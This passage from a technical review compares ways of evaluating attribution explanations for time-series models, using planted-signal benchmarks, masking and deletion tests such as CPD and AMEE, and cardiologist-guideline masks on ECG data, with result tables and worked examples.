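| Gradient | 0.328 | 0.331 | 0.229 | 0.225 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.344 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.300 | 0.294 | 0.247 | 0.241 |
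| Gradient with TSR | 0.381 | 0.399 | 0.326 | 0.335 |

TSR improves the gradient on both layouts, but the low scores overall matter more than the differences between them. If the table refers to the large boxes, which cover over 35 per cent of the grid, random scoring would give an average precision above 0.35. Only the gradient with TSR on Middle Box exceeds that. This agrees with Ismail and colleagues' remark that performance was often close to random.

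TSR also requires many runs of the explainer. On a grid of 50 by 50, examining the channels at every step takes 2,550 runs instead of one, and skipping the least relevant 90 per cent of the steps still leaves 300. A faster variant scores each step once and each channel once, for 100 runs, then multiplies each step's score by each channel's score. The resulting table can only represent a signal that occupies the same channels at every marked step. A planted box has that shape, so this variant has an advantage on the benchmark that it would lose on a signal that moves from one sensor to the next.

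Höllig and colleagues later tested TSR on 60 single-channel and 60 multichannel datasets made with the same method, using a convolutional network and an LSTM. The explainers scored slightly higher on rank accuracy without TSR. TSR had mixed effects on mass accuracy. With single-channel data, it raised the score for the gradient but lowered it for GradientSHAP, a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values. All explainers scored lower on multichannel data, which supports the main finding of the original benchmark. Mass accuracy was lower than rank accuracy on average, meaning that planted inputs tended to rank near the top while much of the total score went to the background.

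### A model with a known formula

A planted region shows where the information is in the data, but a trained network may use only part of it. Crabbé and van der Schaar removed this uncertainty in their first test of Dynamask by writing the model themselves. Its input is a grid of 50 time steps by 50 channels. At chosen steps it returns the sum of the squares of chosen channels, and at all other steps it returns 0. The only inputs that matter are therefore the chosen channels at the chosen steps. In the rare-feature version few channels matter, and in the rare-time version few steps do.

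All five explainers had an AUP of 0.99 or 1.00, so precision did not distinguish them, but their AUR differed widely. In the rare-feature test, Dynamask had an AUR of 0.58, compared with 0.16 for feature permutation and 0.14 for integrated gradients, occlusion and sampled Shapley values. In the rare-time test, Dynamask had 0.68 and the others had between 0.14 and 0.16. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that Dynamask identifies far more of the important inputs.

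The formula suggests instead that the gap in AUR mostly reflects the difference between an on-off heatmap and a graded one, both of which can be right about which inputs matter. With a replacement value of zero, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all score each important input by its square, which is exactly what that input adds to the output. But some input values are much larger than others, so once the largest square is rescaled to 1, the average score over the important inputs can easily be as low as 0.14. Dynamask gets a higher AUR because it pushes its scores towards 0 or 1 and largely discards the differences in size.

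Crabbé and van der Schaar have an argument for the on-off kind. A multichannel series has so many inputs that a heatmap in many shades is hard to read, and they want a measure of how sharp it is. They treat each score m between 0 and 1 as if it were the probability that the input matters, and they pair mask information, the sum of −ln(1 − m) over a region, with a second quantity:

mask entropy = −Σ [m ln m + (1 − m) ln(1 − m)]

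Entropy is highest when every score is 0.5 and is 0 when every score is 0 or 1. In one example, two regions have ten inputs each. In the first region, three inputs score 0.9 and seven score 0. In the second, all ten score 0.5. Both regions carry 6.9 units of information, but the entropy is 0.98 in the first and 6.93 in the second, because only the first region's scores separate important inputs from unimportant ones.

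In the rare-feature test, Dynamask had a mask entropy of 0.7 in the important region, against 11.0 to 12.6 for the other explainers. Part of this gap arises because Dynamask is designed to push its scores to 0 or 1. Entropy, like mask information, is computed from the mask alone, so a mask of randomly placed zeros and ones has an entropy of 0, the best possible value. Low entropy makes a heatmap easier to read but gives no evidence that it is correct.

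### The hidden-state test

In their second experiment, Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a recurrent network on 800 series and compared nine explainers. Each series has 200 steps and three channels, and switches between two hidden states. The label at each step depends on the second channel in one state and on the third in the other, and never on the first. So exactly one of the three readings matters at each step, and which one depends on a state that the network has to infer.

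| Explainer | AUP | AUR | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| The other seven | 0.42–0.63 | 0.20–0.62 | 0.70 or less |

Integrated gradients have the highest AUR, so they would rank first if recall were the only measure. But they achieve this recall by giving high scores to most inputs. With a cut-off of 0.5, they mark 87 per cent of inputs as important when only a third matter, while Dynamask marks 32 per cent.

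The AUPRC values are much closer than the AUP values, so integrated gradients rank the inputs well and do worse mainly because of how their scores are spread. A user who took the top third of the inputs instead of applying a fixed cut-off would see a much smaller difference between the two explainers. Even the 87 per cent may be partly due to the rescaling, because two of the published columns are inconsistent. An AUR of 0.78 is an average score of 0.78 in the important region, which implies a mask information of at least 1.5 per input, or about 60,000 for the 40,000 important inputs in the 200 remaining series. The published figure for integrated gradients is about 5,000. Crabbé and van der Schaar probably rescaled the scores differently for the two measures.

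### Scores on planted data in 2025 and 2026

Planted data remain a standard test for new explainers, although many researchers have moved from Ismail and colleagues' boxes to four datasets named FreqShapes, SeqComb-UV, SeqComb-MV and LowVar. Each has 6,100 series in four classes. FreqShapes has 50 steps and one channel, and the other three have 200 steps and one, four and two channels respectively. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, used all four to test TimeX++. This explainer learns a mask and then turns the masked series into a realistic one before passing it to the classifier. Its forerunner, TimeX, trains a second network to imitate the classifier. The classifier in these tests is a Transformer, and the scores are AUPRC:

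| Explainer | FreqShapes | SeqComb-UV | SeqComb-MV | LowVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.752 | 0.576 | 0.330 | 0.869 |
| Dynamask | 0.220 | 0.442 | 0.314 | 0.139 |
| TimeX | 0.832 | 0.712 | 0.688 | 0.867 |
| TimeX++ | 0.891 | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.947 |

These results are far better than those from 2020, but the tasks differ, so better explainers don't account for all of the improvement. TimeX++ has the best score in 9 of the 12 comparisons on AUPRC, AUP and AUR. Adding channels still seems to lower scores. Integrated gradients fall from 0.576 on the one-channel SeqComb data to 0.330 on the four-channel version, and TimeX++ falls from 0.847 to 0.759. Some of this drop may occur because the signal fills a smaller share of a larger grid, which lowers the score expected by chance.

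The same experiment shows why precision is not enough on its own. On SeqComb-UV, Dynamask has an AUP of 0.878, higher than the 0.816 for integrated gradients. But its AUR is only 0.103, compared with 0.287 for integrated gradients, and its AUPRC is the lowest of the seven explainers. Dynamask's few high scores are mostly in the right place, but it gives very low scores to the rest of the signal.

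Dynamask's poor overall performance is more striking. In the Dynamask paper's hidden-state test, it beat integrated gradients on AUPRC by 0.85 to 0.79. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, it loses to integrated gradients on all four datasets, and by more than 0.5 on FreqShapes and LowVar. The network, data and settings differ between the two papers, so each result may be right for its own conditions, but someone who read only one paper would draw the wrong conclusion about the other's data.

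Other recent figures are just as hard to compare across papers. In *TimeSAE*, Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) explain predictions with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each series from a small number of learned components. They report that it beats eleven other explainers, including TimeX++ and integrated gradients. Their AUPRC on FreqShapes is 0.741, with an AUP of 0.712 and an AUR of 0.689. But in Zheng and colleagues' table, integrated gradients reach 0.752 on FreqShapes and TimeX++ reaches 0.891. The two papers must have set up the test differently, unless one of the figures is wrong. Oublal and colleagues also print 0.741, with the same margin of error, as the score for real electricity data, so a copying mistake is possible.

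In *Beyond Sufficiency*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) use FreqShapes, SeqComb-MV and LowVar to support a criticism of earlier explainers. Many explainers look for a part of the series that is sufficient to preserve the prediction. They argue that, when several parts are correlated, this search may select one that the model could do without. Their example is an electrocardiogram of a heart attack, in which a raised segment in some leads usually occurs together with a lowered segment in others. Either might preserve the diagnosis, even if the model relies mainly on the raised one. Their explainer, TimePNS, therefore also estimates whether the prediction would change if a part were absent. The researchers placed the signal in these datasets themselves, so they can check whether the extra step removes highlights from the background.

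Four newer datasets, MCC-E, MCC-H, MTC-E and MTC-H, contain two-class series with short patterns, or motifs, planted in them. *ShapeX* (2025) tests explainers on them with four kinds of classifier, and integrated gradients have an AUPRC of only 0.15 and 0.31 on two of the sets. *CoLaX* (Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four sets because an identical motif can matter in one series and be irrelevant in another, depending on the trend around it. Marking every copy of the motif therefore lowers precision. CoLaX considers the whole series when it weighs each motif, and Zhang and colleagues report an AUPRC 30 per cent higher on average than the strongest rival's. CoLaX was built for data with this property, so the margin is probably close to the best it can achieve.

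In all five of these papers, the researchers compared an explainer they had invented with others. They also chose the datasets and the classifier, and they had more reason to tune their own method carefully than to tune the others. The scores may still be correct, and planted data at least prevent anyone from choosing the right answer after seeing the heatmaps. But the strongest evidence about explainers already in use still comes from Ismail and colleagues and from Höllig and colleagues, who each compared many existing methods side by side and found no clear winner.

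## The case for informativeness: masking the series and watching the prediction

Planted regions exist only in synthetic data, so a hospital can't use them to check a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. Researchers who favour informativeness think the model can supply the evidence instead. If an attribution marks the inputs that determine a prediction, overwriting those inputs should change the prediction, and overwriting the others should barely change it. Anyone who can run the model can check both claims on real data, without an expert.

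Masking tests can also be fairer than recall on synthetic data. Explanation A in the ten-step example had a recall of only 0.5, but it gets a perfect score on masking tests because they depend on the model's formula, not on where the bump lies.

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series* (2019), an early attempt, assumes that changing the relevant time points should greatly reduce an accurate model's performance. Its replacement values include zero and an "inverse", which is the series' maximum minus the original value. Later tests mostly differ in how many inputs they mask at once and what they measure afterwards.

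### Necessary and sufficient inputs

A deletion test replaces the highlighted inputs and keeps the rest. A retention test keeps the highlighted inputs and replaces the rest. Researchers often call the resulting numbers comprehensiveness and sufficiency:

comprehensiveness = F(x) − F(x with the highlighted inputs replaced)

sufficiency = F(x) − F(x with all the other inputs replaced)

Here F is the probability of the predicted class. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency, because a small difference means the highlighted inputs alone almost reproduce the prediction.

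In the ten-step example the model is p = 0.1 + 0.4(x4 + x5), and it returns 0.9 on the original series. With zero as the replacement value, the two tests give:

| Explanation | p after deleting the marked steps | p after keeping only the marked steps |
|---|---|---|
| A (steps 4, 5) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B (steps 4–7) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| C (steps 1, 4) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both tests expose C, and here they agree on everything. They can disagree if the model combines its inputs differently. Suppose an explanation marks only step 4, and compare three models that all return 0.9 on the original series:

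| Model | p after deleting step 4 | p after keeping only step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 + 0.4(x4 + x5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 + 0.8 max(x4, x5) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 + 0.8 min(x4, x5) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the model with the maximum, step 4 is sufficient but not necessary. It produces the whole prediction on its own, but deleting it changes nothing because step 5 produces the same prediction. In the model with the minimum, step 4 is necessary but not sufficient, so a researcher who ran only the deletion test would conclude that it explains the whole prediction there and is irrelevant in the model with the maximum. The maximum is probably closer to real recordings, where neighbouring readings and overlapping sensors often carry the same information, so a deletion test can understate how much an input matters.

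An explanation that marks steps 4 and 5 passes both tests for all three models, but so does one that marks all ten steps. A fair comparison must therefore let every explainer mark the same number of inputs. *Transformer model to determine spatio-temporal relationships of variables*, a paper about predicting soybean yields, runs both tests on the top 5, 7.5, 10, 15 and 25 per cent of inputs.

### The smallest sufficient region

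Instead of fixing the size in advance, a researcher can search for the smallest region that preserves the prediction. Crabbé and van der Schaar build this search into Dynamask. For a chosen fraction a of the inputs, Dynamask fits a mask that keeps the prediction as close as possible to the original while highlighting about that fraction. It repeats this for several fractions and picks the smallest one that meets the user's error tolerance ε:

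a* = min { a : error(mask of size a) < ε }

Crabbé and van der Schaar call the result an extremal mask. Their test with a known formula, which uses 125 of the 2,500 inputs (5 per cent), gives some evidence that such a search can find the right size. They fitted 50 masks to each series, covering between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the inputs, and the error generally stopped falling as the size approached 5 per cent.

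However, there can be more than one smallest sufficient region. In the model with the maximum, step 4 and step 5 both qualify, and a search that returns one of them does not reveal the other. With this weakness in mind, Ma and colleagues designed TimePNS to check for necessity as well. The sub-sequence length in the SSET experiment comes from a similar search, but for the shortest change that damages the prediction rather than the smallest part that preserves it.

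### Perturbation curves and the degradation score

Another way to avoid choosing one size is to mask the inputs one after another, starting with the highest-scored, and to run the model after each step. Plotting the prediction against the number of masked inputs gives a perturbation curve. If the ranking is good, the curve falls steeply at the start. The usual summary is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average drop over the first K steps:

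AOPC = (1/K) Σ [F(x) − F(x without its k highest-scored inputs)], for k = 1 to K

A high AOPC can be misleading, since masking enough inputs damages the prediction in any order. The degradation score corrects for this by repeating the procedure from the other end:

degradation score = AOPC (most relevant first) − AOPC (least relevant first)

For the original ten-step model, masking all ten steps gives:

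| Ranking | AOPC, most relevant first | AOPC, least relevant first | Degradation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, then the rest | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| 6, 7, 4, 5, then the rest | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Random, on average | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |

The random ranking has an AOPC of 0.44, and masking in the reverse order gives the same value. Its degradation score is therefore 0, which is easier to interpret than the AOPC.

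Masking the least relevant inputs first amounts to a series of retention tests, because the inputs that remain are the highest-scored ones. Insertion tests run the same sequence backwards, starting from a fully masked series and restoring the original values, highest-scored first. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* uses a measure that combines the area under the deletion curve, which should be small, with the area under the insertion curve, which should be large. If both curves use the same replacement values, the difference between these areas is essentially the degradation score.

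The curves take more model runs to compute when the series are long. *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* (2023) therefore masks blocks of 5 per cent and stops at 50 per cent, so that each series needs only ten runs. By contrast, *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* perturbs every test series 27,600 times to cover 25 trained networks, 12 explainers, 23 replacement methods, two region sizes and both orders. The best explainer can also depend on the replacement values, and on electrocardiograms *xECGArch* reports a different one for interpolated values than for zeros.

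### Dynamask on intensive-care records

Crabbé and van der Schaar used a deletion test for their third experiment because they did not know which inputs in the data were truly important. The data come from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Their recurrent network takes 48 hours of 31 channels, including heart rate, blood pressure, laboratory values and age, and predicts whether the patient will die. For each patient, they replaced each reading that an explainer ranked among the most important with its channel's average over the 48 hours, then ran the network again.

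Accuracy and cross-entropy both measure how much replacing the selected readings changes the network's predictions. Accuracy here is the share of patients whose predicted class stays the same, so lower is better for the explainer. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that the network still assigns to its original prediction, so higher is better. By both measures, replacing the readings that Dynamask selected had a larger effect than replacing those selected by any other explainer. Accuracy still stayed high, so the replacement rarely changed the predicted class.

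Dynamask's win is weaker evidence than it appears to be because Dynamask, unlike the rival explainers, was optimised directly for the test score. For this experiment, Crabbé and van der Schaar changed its objective from preserving the prediction to maximising the cross-entropy caused by masking. During fitting, they replaced masked values with a moving average over a window of 48 hours in each direction. Each record is 48 hours long, so the window always covers all of it, and the moving average is practically the same as the average used in the test.

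The replacement also has no effect on age, gender, ethnicity and first admission to intensive care. These are among the 31 channels, but they do not change over the 48 hours, so each value already equals its average. If the network relied heavily on age, an explainer would get no credit for correctly marking it.

A retest suggests that these details matter. In *TIMING*, Jang, Kim and Yang ran 14 explainers on mortality prediction with MIMIC-III and replaced the top 20 per cent of readings with zero. Masking left 97.4 per cent of predictions unchanged for both Dynamask and integrated gradients, with cross-entropies of 0.131 and 0.132 respectively. Dynamask was only slightly ahead on comprehensiveness, with an average drop of 0.016 compared with 0.001. Two newer learned-mask methods did much better. Extrmask, which also learns its replacement values, left 93.2 per cent of predictions unchanged,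 and ContraLSP left 92.1 per cent.

### When positive and negative effects cancel

Jang and colleagues do not accept those last results as proof that Extrmask and ContraLSP are the better explainers, because an ordinary deletion test masks all the top inputs at once. If some of these inputs raised the probability and others lowered it, their effects cancel. An explainer that correctly finds both kinds can then score worse than one that finds only inputs that move the probability in the same direction.

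A variation on the ten-step example shows the problem. Let the model be

p = 0.5 + 0.4x4 − 0.3x5 + 0.1x6

so that p = 0.7 on the original series. The two inputs with the largest effects are steps 4 and 5. An explainer that overlooks negative effects would choose steps 4 and 6 instead.

| Steps removed | p at each stage | Change when both go at once | Sum of the separate changes |
|---|---|---|---|
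| 4, then 5 | 0.7 → 0.3 → 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 4, then 6 | 0.7 → 0.3 → 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The ordinary test prefers the worse ranking by 0.5 to 0.1. Adding up the changes one removal at a time reverses the verdict, and this is what Jang and colleagues propose. Their cumulative prediction difference (CPD) is

CPD = Σ ‖F(x_k) − F(x_{k+1})‖₁, for k = 0 to K − 1

where x_k is the series without the k inputs that have the largest absolute scores, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute changes in all class probabilities. With two classes, the values in the last column of the table double to 1.4 and 1.0. Higher is better. A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation (CPP), removes the lowest-scored inputs first, and there a low value is better.

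To show that the problem occurs in practice, Jang and colleagues ranked the integrated gradients for the MIMIC-III model once by absolute size and once by signed value, which puts inputs with positive scores first. They tested other explainers too, including their own, which is also called TIMING. It is a version of integrated gradients that keeps random stretches of the series at their real values while scaling the rest towards zero.

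| Explainer | Predictions unchanged after masking 10% of the inputs (lower is better) | CPD for 50 inputs (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, by signed value | 85.5% | 0.248 |
| Extrmask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
| Integrated gradients, by absolute size | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |
| TimeX++ | 99.1% | 0.027 |

The same attributions moved from the middle of the table to first place just because the researchers sorted them differently. That is strong evidence against using the ordinary test to compare an explainer that gives signed scores with one that gives only sizes. But sorting by sign and then applying the ordinary deletion test works well for finding the inputs that raised a prediction. A doctor who wants to know why a model predicts death is probably looking for the readings that raised the risk, and Jang and colleagues themselves say that users typically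 want to find the inputs that contribute positively.

Existing measures treat negative scores differently. The deletion and insertion measure in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* ranks inputs by absolute score, so positive and negative effects can cancel. InterpretTime, the other measure in that paper, never masks inputs with zero or negative scores. An explainer that finds negative effects well can score worse on the first measure because of them and gets no credit for them on InterpretTime.

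CPP tests whether the inputs ranked lowest affect the prediction, which a single deletion test misses. When Jang and colleagues removed the inputs that Extrmask and ContraLSP ranked lowest, the predictions changed considerably. They attribute this to the way learned masks tend to give a score of zero to inputs that lower the probability.

The cumulative measures have their own weakness. CPD counts movement in any direction, so a prediction that swings up and down scores highly even if it ends where it began. Jang and colleagues warn that an explainer with signed scores could raise its CPD by alternating positive and negative inputs when ordering them for removal. This would work on many classifiers because they respond most strongly when the probability is near the middle and hardly at all near 0 or 1, and alternating would keep it near the middle. It wouldn't work on an additive model like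 the one above, where the order of removal doesn't affect the sum.

They report that TIMING has the highest CPD on all six real datasets when zero is the replacement, with gains over the next-best explainer of 1 per cent on Freezer and 110 per cent on Boiler. With channel averages as the replacement, TIMING only ties with GradientSHAP on MIMIC-III, at 0.250 each. The same researchers invented TIMING and CPD, so I find the good results for plain integrated gradients, in which they had no stake, more persuasive. That method came within 0.024 of TIMING on MIMIC-III.

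### AMEE: a panel of classifiers

Each of these tests uses a single model. Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2023) use several in *Robust Explainer Recommendation for Time Series Classification*. Their framework, AMEE, takes a labelled dataset and a set of explainers and ranks the explainers in five steps.

1. It trains up to five different classifiers to act as referees. The candidates are a nearest-neighbour method, two methods that turn a series into words (MrSEQL and WEASEL 2.0), ROCKET, which applies thousands of random filters, and a neural network called ResNet. A candidate must be at least as accurate as the average candidate, or at least 90 per cent accurate if the average is above 90.
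2. For each explainer, it replaces the highest-scored 10 per cent of steps in every test series, then 20 per cent, and so on up to 100. It does this with four kinds of replacement: the dataset's mean at that time step, random noise around that mean, the mean of the whole dataset, and random noise around the overall mean.
3. It measures each referee's accuracy at every level and computes the area under the resulting curve, where Δk is the step size (0.1 here) and acc_i is the accuracy after step i:

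   EAUC = ½ Δk Σ (acc_{i−1} + acc_i)

A small area means that accuracy fell quickly. For each pair of referee and replacement, the method rescales the areas so that the best explainer gets 0 and the worst gets 1. It then averages these values for each explainer, rescales the averages to the same range and subtracts them from 1 to get each explainer's Explanation Power.

The rescaling always gives the best explainer a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0, however good or bad they all are. It can also turn small differences into large ones. If three explainers have areas of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 with one referee, they get 0, 0.5 and 1 in step 4. Areas of 0.790, 0.795 and 0.800 with another referee also become 0, 0.5 and 1, although they barely differ. Both referees then have equal influence on the final ranking.

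Nguyen and colleagues guard against the first problem by adding a random explanation and, for synthetic data, an "oracle" that marks exactly the planted steps. They tested AMEE on ten single-channel datasets made with Ismail and colleagues' generator. The random explanation came last every time, and the oracle came first on nine datasets and second on the tenth. On the hardest dataset, the oracle ranked first with all four kinds of replacement combined, but would have ranked sixth with a single kind. An earlier version of the method, which added only weak noise, failed to separate any of the explainers on four of the ten datasets.

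The order of the explainers between these extremes is less certain. Nguyen and colleagues compared Explanation Power with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and report high agreement. But the two measures disagreed on one dataset. GradientSHAP, integrated gradients and the weights of a linear classifier had F1 scores of 0.19, 0.24 and 0.16, below the random explanation's 0.36, while their Explanation Power was between 0.43 and 0.53, above the random explanation's 0. The F1 score may be less reliable here, since it counts only steps with a rescaled score above 0.5, while AMEE uses the whole ranking.

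Of 15 real datasets, SHAP applied to ROCKET ranked first on seven and SHAP applied to MrSEQL on four. The random explanation beat at least one real explainer on 12 of the 15. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the losing explainers had highlighted the wrong parts of the series. They may be right, but a random ranking also scatters its replacements across the whole series, which could confuse a classifier more than overwriting one continuous stretch.

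The rankings can be compared with expert knowledge on three real datasets. For spectra of Arabica and Robusta coffee, the top explainer highlighted a region that reflects chlorogenic acid, one of the known chemical differences between the two. For recordings of actors who either draw a gun or only point a finger, integrated gradients came first, and LIME applied to ROCKET came last and missed the moment when the actor reaches for the gun. For recordings of people jumping, the three best explainers marked the parts of the jump that experts consider critical, while integrated gradients came last and marked the wrong parts. The jump recordings also show why one referee isn't enough. ResNet classified 92 per cent of them correctly, but with ResNet as the only referee, the random explanation would have come first.

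The main objection to AMEE is that it measures how much information a region contains about the labels, rather than faithfulness to a particular model. Jang and colleagues make this point about every score based on accuracy. Accuracy depends on the true labels, so the test shifts attention from the model to the data. If a model has learned a misleading pattern, masking the inputs it relies on can improve its accuracy, and a faithful explanation then gets a bad score.

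Using several referees widens the gap between the two. Suppose one referee uses steps 4 and 5 of the ten-step series and another uses steps 6 and 7. Deleting the steps in A lowers the first referee's probability by 0.8 and leaves the second's unchanged, an average drop of 0.4. Deleting the steps in B lowers both probabilities by 0.8. B therefore scores higher, even if the user wanted an explanation of the first model, for which A is exactly right.

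Nguyen and colleagues would hardly dispute this, because their stated goal is to recommend the best explainer for a dataset, and they define informativeness as relevance to the classification task. A chemist who wants to know which part of a spectrum distinguishes two coffees gets better evidence from several accurate classifiers than from one. But if a hospital has to audit a model it has bought, AMEE's ranking could recommend an explanation that describes other models better than the hospital's model.

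### Forecasts

Masking can push a forecast up or down, and neither direction is better. Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik adapted the area over the perturbation curve to this case in *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2020). For each future step τ, they average the change in the forecast as more inputs disappear, and then average over all future steps:

AOPCR_τ = (1/K) Σ [F_τ(x) − F_τ(x without its k highest-scored inputs)], for k = 1 to K

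They draw the replacement values at random, so they use the expected forecast over many draws. The formula has no absolute value, so changes in opposite directions can cancel, as Jang and colleagues describe. If masking lowers tomorrow's forecast by 5 units and raises the next day's by 5, the average is 0. *WinTSR* (2024) avoids this by using the mean absolute change. It reports comprehensiveness and sufficiency separately for five forecasting models. On a traffic dataset, an explainer that swaps in readings from other series has a comprehensiveness of 7.6 to 12.1 and a sufficiency of 18.2 to 24.6. Keeping only its top inputs changed the forecasts about twice as much as deleting them did, which suggests that it missed much of what the models were using.

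*NVExplain* turns the deletion test into a pass or a fail. Its subject is MOMENT, a pretrained forecasting model that predicts the next 72 steps. For each of these steps, the test replaces the most important past values, or lags, with the channel's mean. The explainer passes if the forecast changes by at least a fraction α of its original value and by at least γ times as much as it does in a control, where γ is greater than 1. The control replaces random lags and the lags that the explainer ranked lowest. The pass rate is the percentage of future steps that meet both conditions:

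| Explainer | Weather | Influenza-like illness | Exchange rates | ETTh1 (industrial monitoring) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.4 | 17.0 | 17.3 | 13.9 |
| Attention weights | 54.2 | 15.6 | 13.3 | 21.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 48.5 | 76.1 | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| TimeSHAP | 64.8 | 44.4 | 67.6 | 99.1 |
| NVExplain, flow version | 96.3 | 67.1 | 88.9 | 99.1 |
| NVExplain, full version | 72.1 | 50.6 | 59.9 | 96.8 |

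The random row is the most useful part of the table because it shows that chance alone produces pass rates of 7 to 17 per cent. Attention weights do no better than chance on two of the four datasets. The rates also depend on α and γ, whose values the paper does not give, and the researchers describe the results as preliminary.

They also report AOPC and a "Gap", which is the difference in AOPC between removing the top-ranked and the bottom-ranked lags, in effect a degradation score. A method can score well on AOPC and poorly on Gap. On the weather data, attention weights have a higher AOPC (0.092) than integrated gradients (0.067) or TimeSHAP (0.071), but their Gap is −0.005, so the lags they ranked lowest mattered at least as much as the ones they ranked highest. On ETTh1, random lags have an AOPC of 0.115 and a Gap of only 0.002.

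The flow version wins or ties on three datasets, but this may be only because it favors recent lags. It tracks how much MOMENT's internal representation changes as the input window slides forward, and scores each lag by summing these changes from the present back to that lag, with recent changes weighted more heavily. No term in the sum can be negative, so the formula as printed always ranks the oldest lags highest. The paper's heatmap shows the reverse, with scores fading smoothly from recent lags to old ones, which suggests an indexing error in the formula. If the scores do follow recency, the explainer marks much the same lags on every series, and its high pass rates show only that recent values matter to a forecast. Random lags are too weak a control to rule this out, but a control that always marked the most recent lags would settle the question.

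## The case for similarity: comparing an explanation with a reference

Masking tests involve only the model, so a heatmap can pass all of them and still mean nothing to its reader. Researchers who favour similarity argue that an explanation is meant for someone, so it should agree with what a competent person would point to, with what a second explainer finds, or with the explanation of a nearly identical case. Tran, Zhang and colleagues object in *InteDisUX* that attribution maps contain too many time points for anyone to use, whereas people prefer explanations that are both simple and informative. Their explainer merges neighbouring time steps into segments and gives each segment one score.

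Similarity here is measured between two explanations, or between an explanation and an annotation, not between the series themselves. It is unrelated to the series distance in the SSET experiment.

### Measures of closeness

If the explanation and the reference both simply mark some inputs, the usual measure is intersection over union:

IoU = inputs marked in both ÷ inputs marked in either

Suppose an expert marks the whole bump in the ten-step series, steps 4 to 7. Explanation A (steps 4 and 5) shares two steps with the expert's region, and together they cover four, so its IoU is 0.5. B (steps 4 to 7) gets 1. C (steps 1 and 4) shares one step out of five and gets 0.2. The similar Dice score divides twice the overlap by the sum of the two regions' sizes, which gives 0.67 for A, 1 for B and 0.33 for C.

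Both measures fall when an explanation marks too much or too little, so they combine precision and recall in one number. But an explanation that marks everything can still score higher than it should. Marking all ten steps gives an IoU of 0.4 and a Dice score of 0.57, both well above C's.

Graded heatmaps need other measures, which differ mainly in what they overlook:

| Measure | What it compares | What it overlooks |
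|---|---|---|
| Spearman (rank) correlation | The order of the scores | The size of the gaps between them |
| Pearson correlation | The shape of the two heatmaps | Overall level and scale |
| Cosine similarity | The direction of the two tables, treated as vectors | Scale |
| Structural similarity | Level, variation and shape within short windows | Patterns longer than a window |
| Euclidean distance | Every score, one by one | Nothing, so it depends on the scale |
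| Dynamic time warping | The two curves after stretching or squeezing time to align them | Shifts in time |

Euclidean distance and time warping can give opposite results. If one heatmap marks steps 4 and 5 and another marks steps 6 and 7, the Euclidean distance between them is 2, but time warping aligns them perfectly and returns 0. Time warping works well for comparing two heartbeats that start at different moments, but it would be a poor way to compare two explanations of the same heartbeat, because the reader mainly wants to know which steps are marked.

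### Cardiologists as the reference

Cardiology is the natural place to use experts, but few researchers do so systematically. In a review cited by *ECG-XPLAIM*, 11 per cent of explainability studies in cardiology involved clinicians as experts, and 43 per cent did not assess the explanations at all. According to *Explainable deep learning-based classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White electrocardiographic signals*, most work on electrocardiograms relies on looking at heatmaps of single cases or classes.

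Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Inspection*, used clinical guidelines instead of one doctor's opinion. The guidelines specify which part of the heartbeat a doctor should inspect for each condition. The researchers turned the guidelines into masks, which cardiologists validated. They trained four convolutional networks, each to detect one condition, on PTB-XL, a public collection of electrocardiograms. Atrioventricular block shows in the PR interval, a low stretch before the tall spike of the heartbeat. Ischaemia, a poor blood supply to the heart muscle, shows in the ST segment, another low stretch just after the spike. Right and left bundle branch block change the shape of the spike.

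They applied 13 gradient-based explainers to these networks, combined the heatmaps of many correctly diagnosed heartbeats, and measured the share of the positive scores that fell inside the mask. This is relevance mass accuracy, with the mask based on a guideline instead of a planted region. The table lists six of the explainers and a random heatmap. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the prediction back through the network one layer at a time, and its SIGN version uses only the sign of each reading.

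| Explainer | Atrioventricular block | Ischaemia | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block | Correlation with signal height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with SIGN | 71.4% | 63.8% | 87.0% | 75.3% | 0.16 |
| Gradient × input | 56.9% | 47.7% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 0.57 |
| Random | 34.0% | 38.1% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 0.00 |
| Gradient | 64.0% | 32.8% | 68.1% | 69.6% | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 28.1% | 29.0% | 96.2% | 80.6% | 0.69 |
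| DeepSHAP | 58.3% | 14.7% | 91.1% | 93.6% | 0.32 |
| LRP | 50.4% | 4.6% | 97.0% | 93.9% | 0.67 |

LRP was nearly perfect on the two conditions that show in the spike but worse than random on ischaemia. Nine of the 13 explainers scored below the random heatmap on at least one condition, and averaging across conditions hides these failures. DeepSHAP ranked sixth by average score after a correction for chance, but second to last when Gumpfer and colleagues ranked the explainers by their worst condition. They argue that the worst case matters more, because a hospital chooses an explainer once and then uses it for whatever condition a patient turns out to have.

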